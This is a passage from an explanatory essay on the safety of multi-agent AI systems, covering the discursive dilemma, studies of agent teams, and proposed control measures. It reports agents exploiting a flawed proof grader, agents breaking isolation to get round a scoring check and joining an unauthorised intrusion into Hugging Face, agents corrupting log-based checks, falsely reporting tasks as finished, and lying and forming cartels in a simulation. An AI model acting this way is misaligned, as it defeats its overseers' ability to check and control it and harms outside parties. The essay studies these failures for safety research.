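This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's judgements will be complete and consistent if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member an equal say, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

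If the group votes only on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it will launch a bike that two of its three members advised against. If it votes only on the launch, it will have no agreed reasons for its decision. The result depends on which question the orchestrator asks, even if every member answers honestly.

If the agents answered the two questions about the bike by tossing coins, the dilemma would come up in six of 64 cases, or about 9%. In very large groups, the figure would approach 25%. Copies of one model would face the dilemma less often because they tend to give the same answers.

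List and Pettit concluded that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, so you can't work out what the group thinks by adding up its members' views. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply this to AI and suggest that a group of agents may have beliefs and motives that differ from its members'. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) also describes a more cautious view, that groups only have intentions in an "as if" sense. Which view is right probably doesn't matter much for safety, because if a group of agents is emptying a company's bank account, someone needs to stop it whether or not it really intends anything.

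### A consultancy that forgot the rules

A group can contradict itself without behaving badly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of AIs also behave worse than their members do alone. In ten of the 12 tasks, the AIs gave business advice in situations based on US enforcement cases. One of these tasks was to make a regional bank more profitable, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were software tasks, one of which involved a news recommender that could get more views by promoting false stories.

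Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers judged mainly by Anthropic's published rules for its models. On the business advice, the single agent scored 2.9 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing the job more often, but it was still 2.3 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

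Much of the problem came from dividing the work. Agents with narrow jobs, like financial projections, did them without raising the ethical concerns that agents with broad roles raised. Other agents ignored those that objected and then stopped including them in emails. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway.

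An ethical rule can get lost when an orchestrator divides a task, just as the definition of a cargo bike did in the market report. The clients had asked for profit, so in a narrow sense the teams kept to their purpose better than the single agent did, but they were worse at respecting the limits on how to pursue profit.

The result doesn't hold for every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the business advice and in one of the software tasks, but it was as large as before in the news recommender. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Better training can evidently help, but a developer has to test the team as well as the model.

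### Are bounded services easier to direct?

Drexler proposed building many limited services partly to address worries about control. A translation service has one job, a budget and a deadline, so it has no use for more power or for plans that outlast the job. People would decide what the whole system is for, and other services could check a plan before anyone carried it out. Drexler also thought people could keep even very capable systems from conspiring, by using systems with different knowledge and objectives and restricting what they could tell one another.

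Gwern Branwen had argued against relying on limited systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool" in his sense only gives answers or advice, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. He expected agents to win economically, because a firm that waits for a person to approve every step will lose to one that doesn't. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from. In his comments on Drexler's proposal, Ngo also thought competition could favour integrated agents.

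Events have mostly supported the critics on this point. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without approval, and some jobs, like running a shop, have no natural end. However, the search subagents in Anthropic's research system are fairly close to what Drexler described, since each gets a question, answers it and stops.

Critics of the services model also worry that a system of limited services could pursue a goal nobody chose. For example, one service might write headlines, another predict which ones people will click on, and a third give more of the budget to whatever gets clicks. Each does what its developer wanted, but together they may fill a news site with outrage. Nobody would find that goal by inspecting the services one at a time.

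Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that the groups agents form may also be more ambitious than the average agent. An agent with a big aim has more reason to recruit others than one with a modest aim, which can often manage alone. This is plausible but speculative, and Anderson himself calls the evidence mixed.

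### One trick and a hundred mathematicians

Google DeepMind accidentally produced a good test of how rule-breaking spreads. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Jack Clark of Anthropic discusses in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which 100 agents were given 71 mathematical problems, some of them conjectures that nobody had proved. All the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and were told not to cheat. They had a forum, private messages, and a library that displayed every proof the automatic grader accepted.

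After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The trick apparently was to change what the notation in a problem meant, so that the grader approved a proof of the wrong theorem. This is the main risk that remains when proofs are formally checked.

| Reaction | Share of agents |
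|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Nearly two thirds of the agents that knew about the trick refused to use it. This didn't help, because a problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution. A vote would have protected the group from 14 cheats among 100 members, but here a single cheat could close a problem for everyone.

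The library was meant to let agents learn from one another's successes, but it also let them learn the trick. Some agents saw fake proofs succeed and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after losing problem after problem to agents that had put in much less effort.

The objectors reported the flaw, suggested repairs and posted public complaints, and one went on strike. But nobody was watching the reporting channel, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The DeepMind researchers see the objections as a promising sign that groups of agents could partly govern themselves if they had better institutions. That seems reasonable, though the percentages come from one run and could easily differ in another. All 100 agents were copies of the same model, yet they reacted differently, so testing one copy wouldn't have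 told the researchers how the others would react.

### Seven agents and too little room

Some collectives don't have a common goal. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents that compete for a shared resource, as medical devices from different manufacturers might for one wireless channel. In each of many rounds, seven small language models each either tried to use the resource or held back. They could see how many had tried in recent rounds, but didn't know how many the resource could serve, which Johnson varied from one to six.

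If demand was within capacity, the agents that had tried gained a point and the others lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scoring was reversed. Johnson compared simple agents with more sophisticated groups that combined different models, learned from their results, and formed factions.

When the resource could serve more than about half of the agents, the sophisticated groups did best and rarely overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, the simplest agents did best. With room for one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. In the simplest group, as Johnson defines it, each of the seven agents has a one in seven chance of trying to use the resource, which would overload it in about 26% of rounds.

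Learning makes agents act alike, so demand swings between too high and too low. Factions reduce these swings a little, because two groups of three that act differently cause smaller swings than seven agents acting alike.

The paper's title claims more than this experiment can support. The simple agents had a big advantage because the experimenter set their odds using the capacity and the number of agents, which the models didn't know. The models were also tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and only predicted the next number in a list, while a separate program sorted them into factions. However, Johnson cites a test of the same game in which more capable commercial models did worse. Still, the safest conclusion is that a simple rule set by someone who knows the whole situation can beat clever agents that each see only part of it.

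### Bad habits and shared illusions

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own computers, then invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information, and reported tasks as finished when they weren't. One shut down its own email program to protect a secret, without checking that the secret was gone.

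Agents also picked up unsafe practices from one another and passed on libellous claims. But they could use the same channels to protect themselves, and in one case they coordinated over a suspicious request. The researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to show that a failure was possible, so the 11 cases don't show how common such failures are. People also started most of what the agents did.

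A much larger group strayed from its task without anyone trying to make it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway. They came to believe, apparently wrongly, that the scoring would check how they had got their answers, and they put a lot of joint effort into getting round that check. About 700 joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

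The agents in this case coordinated very well. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that a collective can do so while holding false beliefs and pursuing unauthorised ends. Correcting the false belief wouldn't necessarily have stopped the intrusion, because an agent can fully understand its situation and still do something it knows it isn't allowed to do.

It is less clear how much the group changed its members. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that took part weren't a random sample. METR also warns that its data were incomplete and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

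### What would better control cost?

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one measure to be enough and propose several layers of protection, hoping that they won't all fail in the same way. The table compares some of these proposals, each of which removes some of what makes a collective useful.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who decided what | Harm that nobody can trace | Someone has to read them |
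| Separate checkers | Team members approving one another's mistakes | Computation and waiting |
| Limits on communication | Tricks and false beliefs spreading | Useful ideas spread more slowly too |
| Rules for agent markets | Fraud between agents with different owners | Fees, deposits and slower deals |
| Human approval | Harmful actions in the outside world | Agents wait while people decide |

Agents can produce records faster than people can review them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 15 working weeks to review them all. According to *The Crowd in the Machine*, agents also tried to corrupt checks that relied on records they controlled. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a log that agents can add to but can't change.

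A checker is more useful if it isn't part of the team. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, reviewers inside the team tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Anderson recommends checkers from a different model family, because the same situation can make many copies of one model go wrong together. Using a different family reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it.

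Limiting communication between agents may reduce their performance surprisingly little. Splitting a hundred agents into ten separate teams of ten cuts the number of possible channels from 4,950 to 450, and a trick that one team finds stays within that team. Small separate teams also did better than one big team in the trial by Wang and colleagues, though agents that write parts of one large program need more contact.

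Developers also have to enforce the limits, as OpenAI discovered. Clark suggests giving agents an official way to talk and monitoring it, because otherwise they tend to find unofficial ways. This is compatible with the limits, since a few channels are easier to monitor than thousands.

For agents with different owners, Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which every agent has a verified identity linked to a legal owner. An agent would leave a deposit before taking on a risky job and lose the deposit if it misbehaved. Small charges on messages would discourage spam, and automatic controls would slow trading when activity looked dangerous. They acknowledge that safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for safety.

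If these rules make dealing with outside agents slower and more expensive, then by Coase's reasoning firms have a reason to do more of the work themselves, where the rules don't apply. A deposit also means little between two agents that belong to the same company.

Another option is to isolate the market from the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects the right degree of isolation to differ between sectors, and agents for high-risk work might start in a sealed environment. But agents in a sealed market can't trade with anyone outside it, and any connection that lets them do so can also let harm spread beyond the market.

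Developers could instead train agents to resist bad influences, but a team needs members that accept instructions from other agents. OpenAI believes that training agents to accept them contributed to the July incident. But Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it began to lie and form illegal cartels in a competitive version of the vending-machine simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training, along with some business training, from a later model.

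People could approve every important action, but that soon becomes expensive. If 1,000 agents each make one request an hour and a person needs two minutes to judge it, the company needs 33 reviewers working at all times, or about 140 full-time staff to cover the whole week. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 14 full-time staff, but someone would still have to identify that tenth, probably from the agents' own descriptions of the proposed actions.
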